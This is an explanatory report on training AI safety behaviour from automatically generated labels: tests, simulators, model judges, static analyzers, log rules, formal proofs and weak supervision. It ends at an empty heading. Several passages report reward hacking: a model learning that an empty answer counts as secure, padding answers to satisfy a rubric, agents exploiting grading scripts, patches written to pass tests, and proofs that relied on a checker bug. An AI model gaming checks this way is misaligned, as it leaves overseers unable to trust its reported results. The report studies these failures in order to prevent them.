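# Can safety be learned from automatically generated labels without human judgment?

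## What an automatic safety label is

An automatic safety label is a judgment on one example (safe or unsafe, better or worse, a type of traffic scenario) that a machine produces without a person looking at that example. Machine-learning systems learn safe behavior largely from labeled examples, such as a reply marked as harmful, a program marked as having a security hole, or a drive marked as ending in a crash. People used to supply most of these labels, but human labeling is slow and expensive, so developers now get many of them from programs, simulators and other AI models. Whether a system can learn safety from automatic labels depends on how closely they match the property its designers care about and on how the incorrect ones affect what it learns.

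Test suites are probably the most familiar source of automatic labels. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that an AI coding agent wrote for mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby, to fix a security bug that let a program read memory it should not have accessed. An automatic check ran the patched version on the one input known to crash the old version, and passed the patch because it did not crash. Larger suites have stricter requirements. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) reports that in SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, a patch succeeds only if every test that failed because of the bug now passes and every test that passed before still passes. A checker is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an output or action has some property.

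A driving simulator produces labels as a by-product of running. In CARLA, a widely used simulator, researchers can attach a collision detector to a simulated car. According to CARLA's *Sensors reference*, the detector registers an event whenever the car hits something and records the time, the other object and the impulse of the impact. A program can easily turn these events into a number for training, for instance by subtracting a point for every collision.

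Harmful language doesn't cause an event that software can detect, such as a crash, so developers ask a model to label it. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a language model a conversation with two possible replies, A and B, and asked which was less harmful. One version of the question asked which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The researchers used the probabilities the model gave to A and B as the label. A language or vision-language model used this way is called a model judge.

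### Where people remain

Nobody looked at the mruby patch, the collision or the two replies before they were labeled, but people had shaped all of those labels. Human judgment can enter at four points: choosing the property the system should have; writing the rule, test or list of principles (called a "constitution" when a model is the judge) that stands for that property; labeling each case; and auditing the trained system.

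Usually only the labeling is automated. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic researchers chose harmlessness as a goal, wrote 16 principles in what they call an ad hoc manner, and paid crowdworkers to compare the finished models. The division of work is similar in driving research. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers without any recordings of human drivers. The team still had to decide to reward the policy for reaching its goal and penalize it for colliding, drifting out of its lane, or running a red light. After testing, they reviewed the recorded collisions to determine who had caused them.

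"Without human judgment" nearly always means that no person labels the individual cases, though people are usually still involved in other ways. The rest of this report uses the phrase in that sense.

The change gives whoever writes the rule much more influence over the labels. Bai and colleagues obtained 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from their model judge and drew one of 16 principles at random for each, so a single principle governed more than 11,000 labels on average. A badly worded principle can therefore bias thousands of labels in the same direction, while a crowdworker who misreads a question spoils only one.

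### How a label enters training

In supervised learning, training adjusts a model to bring its predictions closer to the labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a message. Labels can also determine which examples a model learns to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training a language model on prompts paired with good responses until it imitates them. People traditionally write those responses, but a developer can instead have a checker or a model judge select acceptable ones from a large amount of machine-written text.

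In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply or drives a stretch of road and receives a number, the reward, rather than a target answer. Training makes high-reward behavior more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a checker supplies the reward, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model judge does.

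In ordinary supervised learning, the examples and the mistakes in their labels are fixed before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new examples for the labeler, and it produces more of whatever earned reward before. A labeling mistake that affects one odd kind of answer may never come up in a fixed dataset, but it can come up constantly once a policy has found that kind of answer and received reward for it.

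For many safety properties, comparing two responses is easier than scoring one, so a lot of training data comes as preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label for the better one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's response is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's response, labeled as better, names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

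A reward model is a model that learns from many such pairs to give any single response a score. The usual assumption, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is that only the gap between two scores matters. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. This is a limitation for safety, because a preference pair identifies the less harmful reply even when both are dangerous, so it doesn't show whether either is harmless. Constitutional AI used its labels first as targets for a model of this kind and then,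 through that model's scores, as reward.

Reinforcement learning can also compare answers during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores several answers to the same prompt relative to each other. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides GRPO into four steps: sample a group of answers, score each one, normalize the scores within the group, and update the policy.

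Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a checker gives two of them a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Each accepted answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each rejected answer about −0.58. The update makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the checker accepts all eight answers, or none, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

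The arithmetic is the same whether or not the checker is right. If all eight answers are wrong and the checker accepts one by mistake, that answer scores about +2.65. This is a stronger push than either accepted answer received in the first case, because this answer is the only one accepted in its group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

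### Counting a labeler's mistakes

A labeler that says yes or no can go wrong in two directions. A false accept is an automatic label that approves unsafe or wrong behavior. A false reject disapproves of behavior that is safe or correct. The false-accept rate is the share of all bad examples that the labeler approves, and the false-reject rate is the share of all good examples that it turns down. (The share of approved examples that are bad is another quantity, and it depends on how common bad examples are to begin with.) Youden's J puts the two rates into one number:

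J = 1 − false-accept rate − false-reject rate

A perfect labeler has a J of 1. At 0, a labeler approves bad examples as often as good ones, so its labels carry no information, and below 0 it approves bad examples more often.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two labelers on MATH-500, a set of math problems with known answers. One was a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with the answer key, and the other was a language model. The counts below apply those rates to 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers and include, for comparison, an imaginary labeler that approves everything.

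| Labeler | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (false rejects) | Wrong answers accepted (false accepts) | Wrong answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 896 | 104 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Language model | 838 | 162 | 336 | 664 | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is a poor substitute for J in safety work because bad examples tend to be rare. If 950 of every 1,000 replies are harmless, a labeler that approves everything is right 95% of the time, but its J is zero. Rad and colleagues derive that, when label errors are random, the sign of J determines whether training makes the policy better or worse.

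J doesn't distinguish between approving unsafe replies and rejecting safe ones. A labeler that approves 30% of unsafe replies and never rejects a safe one has a J of 0.7, and so does a labeler that rejects 30% of safe replies and never approves an unsafe one. Few people responsible for a deployed system would consider the two interchangeable. Calculating J also requires the true answer for each example. Mathematics has answer keys, but for harmful speech the nearest equivalent is usually a set of human labels, so evaluating a harm judge this way still depends on human judgment.

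"False positive" refers to opposite mistakes in neighboring fields, so a false-positive rate in the original papers can measure either one. In work on reward checkers, including Gupta and Joshi's survey, "positive" means that the response earned the reward, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepted (a false accept). For a classifier that looks for harmful content, "positive" commonly means that it found some, so a false positive is a harmless message that it flagged (a false reject). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using the term "accepted errors" for responses that satisfy the checker but fail the intended task.

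### Labeler error and criterion error

Counts of false accepts and false rejects don't show why a label was wrong. Sometimes the cause is labeler error, which means the labeler misapplied its own criterion. For example, an answer checker is supposed to accept any answer equal to the one in the key, but a checker that only compares text may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". A better program removes this kind of error.

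In other cases the labeler applies its criterion correctly, but the criterion misses the intended property, which is what the designers wanted the label to track. The Apple driving policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 test scenarios built from recordings of real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed 55.6% of them to unavoidable behavior by the other simulated cars, such as swerving straight into the policy's car. Another 41.7% came from scenarios that started with the car already in collision, typically with a pedestrian. They considered the remaining five avoidable and the policy's own fault. The team was judging its own system, so the exact split deserves some caution, but a pedestrian who overlaps the car at the first instant leaves little room for judgment. All 187 labels were correct as records of contact, but on the team's account 182 were false rejects as labels for bad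 driving.

A more capable labeler does not help with criterion error, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two problems in an experiment. It trained a model on medical prompts, using a strong language model to check each answer against a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should contain. Other strong models then compared the trained model with the original. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole without it. The rubric rewarded completeness more than it penalized padding, inaccuracy and irrelevance, so the model learned to be complete. Because both verdicts came from models, the experiment does not settle which answers a doctor would choose. It does show a large gap between rubric-based and overall judgments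 by the same class of judge, which stronger checking narrowed but did not close.

The mruby patch is also a criterion error, in this case a false accept. Ruby's compiler is supposed to pack the arguments of a function call into an array when there are 15 or more of them. In one situation it didn't, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code tried to read an array that was not there. The agent added a check where the crash occurred but did not change the compiler. The reported crash stopped, as the label recorded, but a similar operation on arrays could still read out of bounds. And if the first argument was itself an array, the program would treat it as the whole argument list and silently compute with the wrong values.

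Shen and colleagues responded by changing what counts as a fix. On their benchmark, the three best agents passed more than 97% of tasks when a patch only had to stop the original crash. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the patch also had to withstand several related inputs, and to roughly half when the program had to keep behaving correctly on ordinary inputs.

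## Labels from programs: tests, static analysis and proofs

The automatic check on the mruby patch gave the wrong label because it tried only one input. A program can label a safety property reliably when people can state the property exactly, the program has a record of everything the property depends on, and the check covers the cases that matter.

Suppose a company wants its coding agent to leave other people's files alone. If the operating system logs every write, a short script can check the whole log for changes outside the project folder. "The agent changed nothing important" is too vague to check until someone specifies which files are important. "The owner agreed to the change" is precise enough, but a script cannot check it if the owner agreed by phone. And a script that looks only for deleted files will miss the ones the agent overwrote.

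Comparing the final answer to a math problem with an answer key comes close to meeting all three conditions, but checkers still make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based answer checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 in mathematics, meaning that at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Their recall, the share of right answers they accept, averages only 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions it falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, probably because correct answers in science can take more forms. One audit in the survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, most often differing from the key in language, formatting or notation. Settings also matter a great deal, with four configurations of widely used math checkers accepting between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

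Nearly all of these errors are false rejects, which discard good answers but seldom reward bad ones. Software checkers more often make the opposite error, accepting bad code.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A program gets a positive label if it passes every test in the suite, but that label gives no information about inputs outside the suite.

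Some test suites are very small. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises used for training, has about three tests per task, while its extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) rewarded a small model for passing the original tests, then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extended tests rejected. About 48% contained real bugs. The audit confirmed no bug in the rest, so the larger suite is imperfect too. Rerunning a weak suite doesn't help, because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

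Test suites for real software have similar gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches meant to pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' own fix. The tests accepted a wrong patch on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people screened for quality. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a figure of 28.5% from an early version of the audit, which also counted three tasks where the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix.

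The corrected figure is also only one of several possible answers:

| Model writing the patches | Tasks accepting a patch that behaves differently from the real fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

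The right-hand column is stricter because a patch that differs from the developers' fix somewhere else may be a valid alternative. These percentages count tasks in which the attacking model found at least one gap, so they are not false-accept rates. The tests were the same in every row, but the stronger model found gaps in more than twice as many tasks as the weaker one when both were given the same information. A policy that improves during training may also find gaps that it could not have found at the start.

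Wrong patches have already reached training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts at fixing bugs, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes and found that 19.4% behaved differently on an input described in the bug report. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results, but a model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%. One patch judged wrong removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. In a second public training set, the share of patches judged wrong was 5.4%. No person labeled any of these cases, so these error estimates also depend on automatic labels.

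A language model can easily write more tests to catch wrong patches, but those tests can also reject correct ones. In Rajan's audit, 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the developers' correct fix. Adding them to the suite would have replaced false accepts with false rejects. Asking another model whether a test blocked a given wrong patch did not help much. Only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were right.

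Running each new test on both the correct patch and the wrong one worked far better. A test works if the correct patch passes it and the wrong one fails, and Rajan eventually obtained such tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set. But the method needs a correct fix for comparison, and for most real software that means code that a human developer wrote.

### Static analyzers for security flaws

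A static analyzer reads source code without running it and looks for patterns that its rules describe. In Python, for example, the function `yaml.load` can be dangerous on a file from an untrusted source, so a rule can flag it and suggest `yaml.safe_load`. More elaborate rules check whether text typed by a user can reach a sensitive operation such as a system command. The analyzer lists its findings, and a training program can label the code unsafe if any finding exceeds a chosen severity.

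A static analyzer doesn't run the code, so it can find a flaw that no test input would have triggered. But Rice's theorem implies that no analyzer can answer a nontrivial question about program behavior correctly for every program, so analyzers have to approximate. They also miss any weakness for which nobody has written a rule.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) used labels of this kind to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write secure Python. The model was first fine-tuned on examples of reasoning about security rules, keeping only those whose final answers passed automatic checks, and then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Amazon's analyzer CodeGuru checked the code for flaws of medium or higher severity, unit tests checked whether it worked, and model judges assessed what neither could check, such as whether a reply helped someone carry out an attack.

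The first version of the reward had a loophole. An empty answer has no security flaws, so the model learned that writing no code always counted as secure. The team changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. They kept the reward for refusals fairly high because the model should refuse some requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

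Under GRPO, the revised reward can still push the model toward refusing. Suppose eight answers to a harmless request include two with secure code, two refusals and four with vulnerable code. The average reward is 0.45, and the normalized scores are about +1.21 for secure code, +0.77 for a refusal and −0.99 for vulnerable code, so training makes refusals more likely as well as secure code. The team countered this by mixing in ordinary security questions and penalizing the model for refusing them.

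Liu and colleagues report that the finished model was safer than several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But they used their automatic checks for both training and evaluation, and an analyzer cannot detect a weakness in the trained model if it has no rule for that weakness.

Such weaknesses are probably numerous. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, while the standard public catalog of software weaknesses lists 943 types. PurpCode also ran the analyzer on 8,005 pieces of code taken from just before developers fixed a known vulnerability, and the analyzer confirmed a flaw in only 1,934 of them (24%). This suggests that "no findings" is a weak label for "secure", though it isn't a clean measure of the analyzer's false-accept rate, since some flaws may have been below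 the severity threshold or involved code outside the snippet.

Two projects handled the empty-answer problem differently. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot, combined unit tests with Bandit, an open-source analyzer for Python. Code that passed its tests but triggered serious findings earned a lower reward, and code that passed only some tests earned partial credit. The model so rarely passed every test that it would have learned almost nothing from an all-or-nothing reward. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaced the analyzer with a model trained to detect vulnerabilities. It also penalized programs whose length differed greatly from what the model had written before security training. This penalty catches empty files, though length is only a rough measure of whether code still works.

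An analyzer follows fixed rules, so it repeats the same mistakes on the same kind of code. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed in arithmetic experiments that when a checker consistently accepts certain wrong answers, a model's progress can stall or even reverse.

### Rules over an agent's recorded actions

An AI agent that answers customers or manages files acts by calling tools, and software can log every call. A written policy for the agent then becomes a set of rules about the log. Some concern single actions, such as "never delete a customer's account". Others concern the order of actions, and temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can express them exactly. "Issue no refund until the customer's identity has been verified" becomes

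¬refund W verified

The symbol ¬ means "not", and W means "weak until". The left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. A script can check the rule in one pass through the log, failing the agent as soon as it reaches a refund with no earlier verification.

Rules that forbid something are easier to use as labels than rules that require something, because a single forbidden action is enough to show a violation. If the agent must eventually answer every complaint, an unfinished log can never show a violation, since the agent could still answer later. The usual solution is to add a deadline.

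Once the agent has verified one customer, the refund rule's formula permits refunds to everyone. This criterion error is easy to overlook, but a formula that tracks each customer separately would fix it. Other gaps come from the record. The log shows that the agent called the verification tool, but it may not show whether the customer's documents were genuine. It may also omit the agent's chat messages, which could have revealed someone's private data without any tool call. The agent also must not be able to edit the log or the script, since changing them may be easier than following the rule.

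Evidence on how well such labels work in training is scarce. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ran to September 2026, write that no training studies of checkers for agents exist yet and that what is known comes from audits. In one audit of 13 leading models, the rate at which models exploited weaknesses in the scripts grading their tool use ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Strengthening the scripts and the environment around them cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' task success. These results come from finished models, so they do not show how far an agent would go to find gaps in a written policy if that policy were its source of reward for thousands of training steps.

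### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every case at once. Someone writes the property as a formal statement, such as "for every input, this program ends without an error". A person or a model then writes a proof in a language such as Rocq or Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true, no matter who wrote it.

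Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a formal statement about all inputs, and Claude wrote a proof for the Rocq kernel to check. Claude also patched the bugs it found.

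EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee each of the 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test suite could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The guarantee applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and assumes that Linux behaves as the team modeled it.

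The difference from testing was large in practice. *Pre-QED* (2026), a later analysis of the project, notes that the project uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. The proofs are far too long for people to read, totaling about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks them. People do have to read the statements, where mistakes remain possible.

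Each statement in the project described one test program, which used a library in one particular way. *Pre-QED* points out that a proof of such a statement can be valid even if the library has bugs that appear when other software uses it differently. It also publishes broader statements, covering all permitted uses of 29 libraries, as open challenges.

Proofs are also difficult to use as labels. An accepted proof shows that a property holds, but a missing proof may only mean that the prover couldn't find one. Anthropic published specifications that it could not prove for some programs. Labeling all of those programs unsafe might produce many false rejects.

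Mathematics offers the best evidence on how often formal statements fail to match their intended meaning, because researchers already train and test models on large collections of problems written in Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five such collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they produced a machine-checked proof of a defect, such as a false statement or contradictory assumptions. The warnings include false alarms and repeats across versions of the same collection, so their total can't be used to calculate an error rate.

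Some defects in a formal statement make it impossible to prove, and others make it trivial. If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept a proof that has nothing to do with the original problem. Lean also has conventions that differ from ordinary arithmetic. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose an engineer used natural numbers to write the rule "keep at least ten meters from the car ahead" as "distance − 10 ≥ 0". The statement would be true at every distance, including zero.

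Automating the translation from ordinary language into formal statements doesn't avoid the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translated answers to math problems into formal statements and then proved them. Its precision was 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers that passed the proof check was wrong.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in older versions of Lean that let some proofs appear to succeed without normal kernel checking. At least three published proofs by the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, but the researchers expect models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit any similar loophole that raises their reward.

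### Which safety properties a program can decide

All four kinds of checker fail to check some properties because nobody has written them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, an online shop's software can let a customer use the same gift card twice without crashing or corrupting its memory. Once a developer writes the rule "each card works once", a test can easily check it, but noticing that the rule is needed is harder.

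The table sorts common safety properties by whether a program can label them in practice. For the first group, we assume that the rule and the record are both correct.

| Safety property | Can a program decide it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called no forbidden tool | Yes | The log contains every call, provided the agent cannot alter it |
| The agent verified the customer before issuing a refund | Yes, as a matter of order | The log shows which call came first, though not whether the customer's documents were genuine |
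| The program does not crash on any input up to a fixed size | Yes, if someone finds a proof | The proof covers all inputs, but only for the modeled machine and the stated use |
| The simulated car touched nothing | Yes | The simulator records every contact |
| The patch fixes the bug and breaks nothing else | In part | Tests cover only some inputs, and a stronger model finds more of the gaps |
| The code has no security vulnerabilities | In part | Analyzers have rules for only some known weaknesses |
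| The agent revealed no private data | In part | A program can search for known names and numbers, but a paraphrase or a telling detail can identify someone too |
| The software follows rules that its developers never wrote down | No | There is no statement to check until someone writes the rule |
| The person asking for the code has no harmful purpose | No | An attacker and a security tester can send the same request |
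| The reply will not harm the person who reads it | No | Harm depends on the reader's situation and on later events, which the text does not record |
| The formal statement says what its authors meant | No | The kernel has the statement, but no record of the intention behind it |

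## Weak supervision: combining many unreliable labels

Weak supervision trains a model on labels inferred from several cheap but unreliable sources, instead of on labels assigned by hand. To label threatening messages, for example, one program might look for violent verbs next to the word "you", another might count how many users reported the message, and a third might check whether a news organization posted it. All three will make many mistakes, and none can decide alone whether a message is a threat, but each can provide some evidence.

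Weak supervision suits safety properties that can't be reduced to one rule. The hard part is deciding how much to trust each source of labels without correct labels to test it against.

### From votes to training labels

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) gave weak supervision its modern form. People write labeling functions, short programs that take an example and either vote for a label or abstain. A function for threats might return +1 for "unsafe", −1 for "safe" and 0 to abstain. Because it can abstain, a function can be useful without covering every case. For example, a function that recognizes news organizations can vote "safe" on their posts and abstain on everything else.

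Software called a label model then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree with one another, since it has no correct answers to compare their votes with. It uses the votes and the estimated accuracies to calculate the probability that each example is unsafe.

Finally, a model such as a neural network trains on the examples and their probabilities. If a message has a 70% chance of being unsafe, the training loss weights "unsafe" by 0.7 and "safe" by 0.3, so an uncertain label has less influence than a nearly certain one. The final model processes the whole message and can pick up clues that no function checks for.

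The label model builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 for estimating the error rates of several observers who judge the same cases. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess, then makes a better guess that gives reliable observers more weight. It repeats these two steps until the answers stop changing. Ratner and colleagues applied the idea to programs and let users declare which programs depend on each other.

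They also proved that, with a fixed set of functions, adding unlabeled examples reduces the final model's error at the same rate as adding hand-labeled examples does in ordinary training. The proof depends on two demanding assumptions, that the label model correctly describes how the votes arise and that an example contains no information about the true label beyond what the votes contain. A threat phrased in words that no function checks for violates the second assumption.

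### Recovering accuracy from agreement

With three functions, we can measure their accuracy without correct answers, using a little algebra. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the following derivation.

Suppose three functions each vote +1 or −1 on every example, and let Y be the true label, also +1 or −1. Function 1's vote multiplied by Y is +1 when the function is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product over all examples, a₁, is the function's accuracy minus its error rate. An accuracy of 0.9 gives an a₁ of 0.8, and random guessing gives 0. If the function is equally accurate on safe and unsafe examples, a₁ equals Youden's J.

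Nobody can calculate a₁ directly, because Y is unknown. But anyone can multiply the votes of functions 1 and 2 and take the average, M₁₂, which is the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree. Y times Y is always 1, so multiplying the two votes gives the same result as multiplying (vote 1 × Y) by (vote 2 × Y). If the two functions' errors are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages:

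M₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

The same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying M₁₂ by M₁₃ and dividing by M₂₃ cancels a₂ and a₃:

a₁² = M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃

For example, three functions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their agreements are M₁₂ = 0.48, M₁₃ = 0.32 and M₂₃ = 0.24. From these agreements alone, a label model calculates 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to the first function's correct accuracy of 0.9.

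Using the functions' accuracies makes the labels more informative than a majority vote. Suppose half of all messages are unsafe. If all three functions vote "unsafe", the probability that the message is unsafe is 99%. If functions 2 and 3 vote "unsafe" and function 1 votes "safe", the probability is only 51%, because function 1 is the most accurate. A majority vote would record "unsafe" in both cases.

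This simple version assumes that each function is about equally accurate on safe and unsafe examples. A list of violent words usually isn't, because it misses many threats but rarely flags safe text such as a recipe. Dawid and Skene's model avoids this assumption by estimating separate error rates for each true label, but it still assumes that the functions' errors are independent.

### Where agreement misleads

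The table applies the formula to the same three functions and to three situations in which it fails.

| Situation | True accuracies | Accuracies from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Functions 2 and 3 are copies of one function | 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.74, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Every vote is inverted | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| All three are also wrong on the same tenth of the examples | 0.81, 0.72, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.83, 0.74 |

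Functions 2 and 3 are copies and always agree, so M₂₃ is 1, while M₁₂ and M₁₃ are both 0.48. The formula gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1, so a₁ is 0.48 and function 1, the best function, appears to be only 74% accurate. The copies appear perfect, so the label model follows them on every example with complete confidence. Its labels are right 80% of the time, although function 1 alone is right 90% of the time.

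A label model can badly misjudge the accuracy of its labeling functions if it wrongly assumes they are independent. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with ten functions. Five are identical and no better than a coin toss, and the other five are independent and 99% accurate. A model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the identical functions are 100% accurate and the good ones 50%.

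Exact copies are rare, but people often write functions that search for similar phrases or use overlapping databases. Shared errors can't be detected from the agreements among only three functions, because three unknown accuracies can be chosen to match the three agreements exactly. A fourth function makes a test possible, because M₁₂ × M₃₄, M₁₃ × M₂₄ and M₁₄ × M₂₃ must be equal if all four functions are independent. Adding an independent function with an accuracy of 0.7 to the example with copies gives about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.32, so some of the functions must share errors.

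The votes still don't identify which pairs of functions are related. Functions 2 and 3 could be copies with an accuracy of 0.8, or they could both be perfect while functions 1 and 4 share some mistakes. Both explanations fit all six pairwise agreement rates exactly. Software needs a further assumption to choose between them, such as that few pairs are related.

Agreement also can't distinguish three good functions from three equally bad ones, because each pair would agree exactly as often if every function voted the opposite way. Fu and colleagues can therefore recover only the size of each a, and they determine the sign by assuming that the functions are better than random on average. This is usually safe. But a word list that mostly catches people quoting abuse in order to report it would be worse than random, and if several lists were built the same way, their agreement would make them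 look accurate.

Shared blind spots are the most serious of these failures for safety, because adding more functions cannot reveal them. Suppose all three functions miss threats written in a local slang, which make up a tenth of the messages. The functions agree on all of these messages, just as they would if their labels were correct. As the last row of the table shows, their estimated accuracies rise slightly while their true accuracies fall by seven to nine points. Telling shared errors from correct agreement requires information from outside the votes, such as a small sample labeled by people.

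### What hand-written functions achieved

Snorkel, the software that Ratner and colleagues built on data programming, made weak supervision widely known. Their main results come from information extraction and medical images rather than safety, and predate today's language models. In one task, a model had to find pairs of spouses mentioned in news articles. With 11 labeling functions and no hand-labeled training data, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100) of 54.2, the same as a model trained on hand labels. In a task that involved finding links between chemicals and diseases, the scores were 45.3 with Snorkel and 47.3 with hand labels. Across the tasks with a hand-labeled comparison, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of hand supervision.

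The researchers also ran a one-day workshop in which biomedical researchers learned the software and wrote functions for the spouse task. The participants' models averaged an F1 of 30.4, against 20.9 for models trained on seven hours of crowdworker labeling. Participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7. Those with low scores tended to write few functions that recognized negative examples, which people find harder to describe. A safety team would probably have a similar problem, because signs of a threat are easier to list than signs that a message is harmless.

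The final model, a neural network, sometimes recognized cases that no function covered. For example, all 33 functions abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the model still identified magnesium as a cause of the disease. The 2016 theorem doesn't explain this success, because it assumes that the text adds no information beyond the votes.

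Snorkel can also find functions whose votes agree unusually often and model them as related. The researchers applied this step to 125 functions pooled from the workshop, many of them probably redundant, and got labels with an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's functions.

People still labeled data by hand, though not for training. The spouse task used 2,796 hand-labeled examples for development and 2,697 for the final test. The researchers needed these examples to know whether the automatically generated labels were any good.

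### Language models as labeling functions

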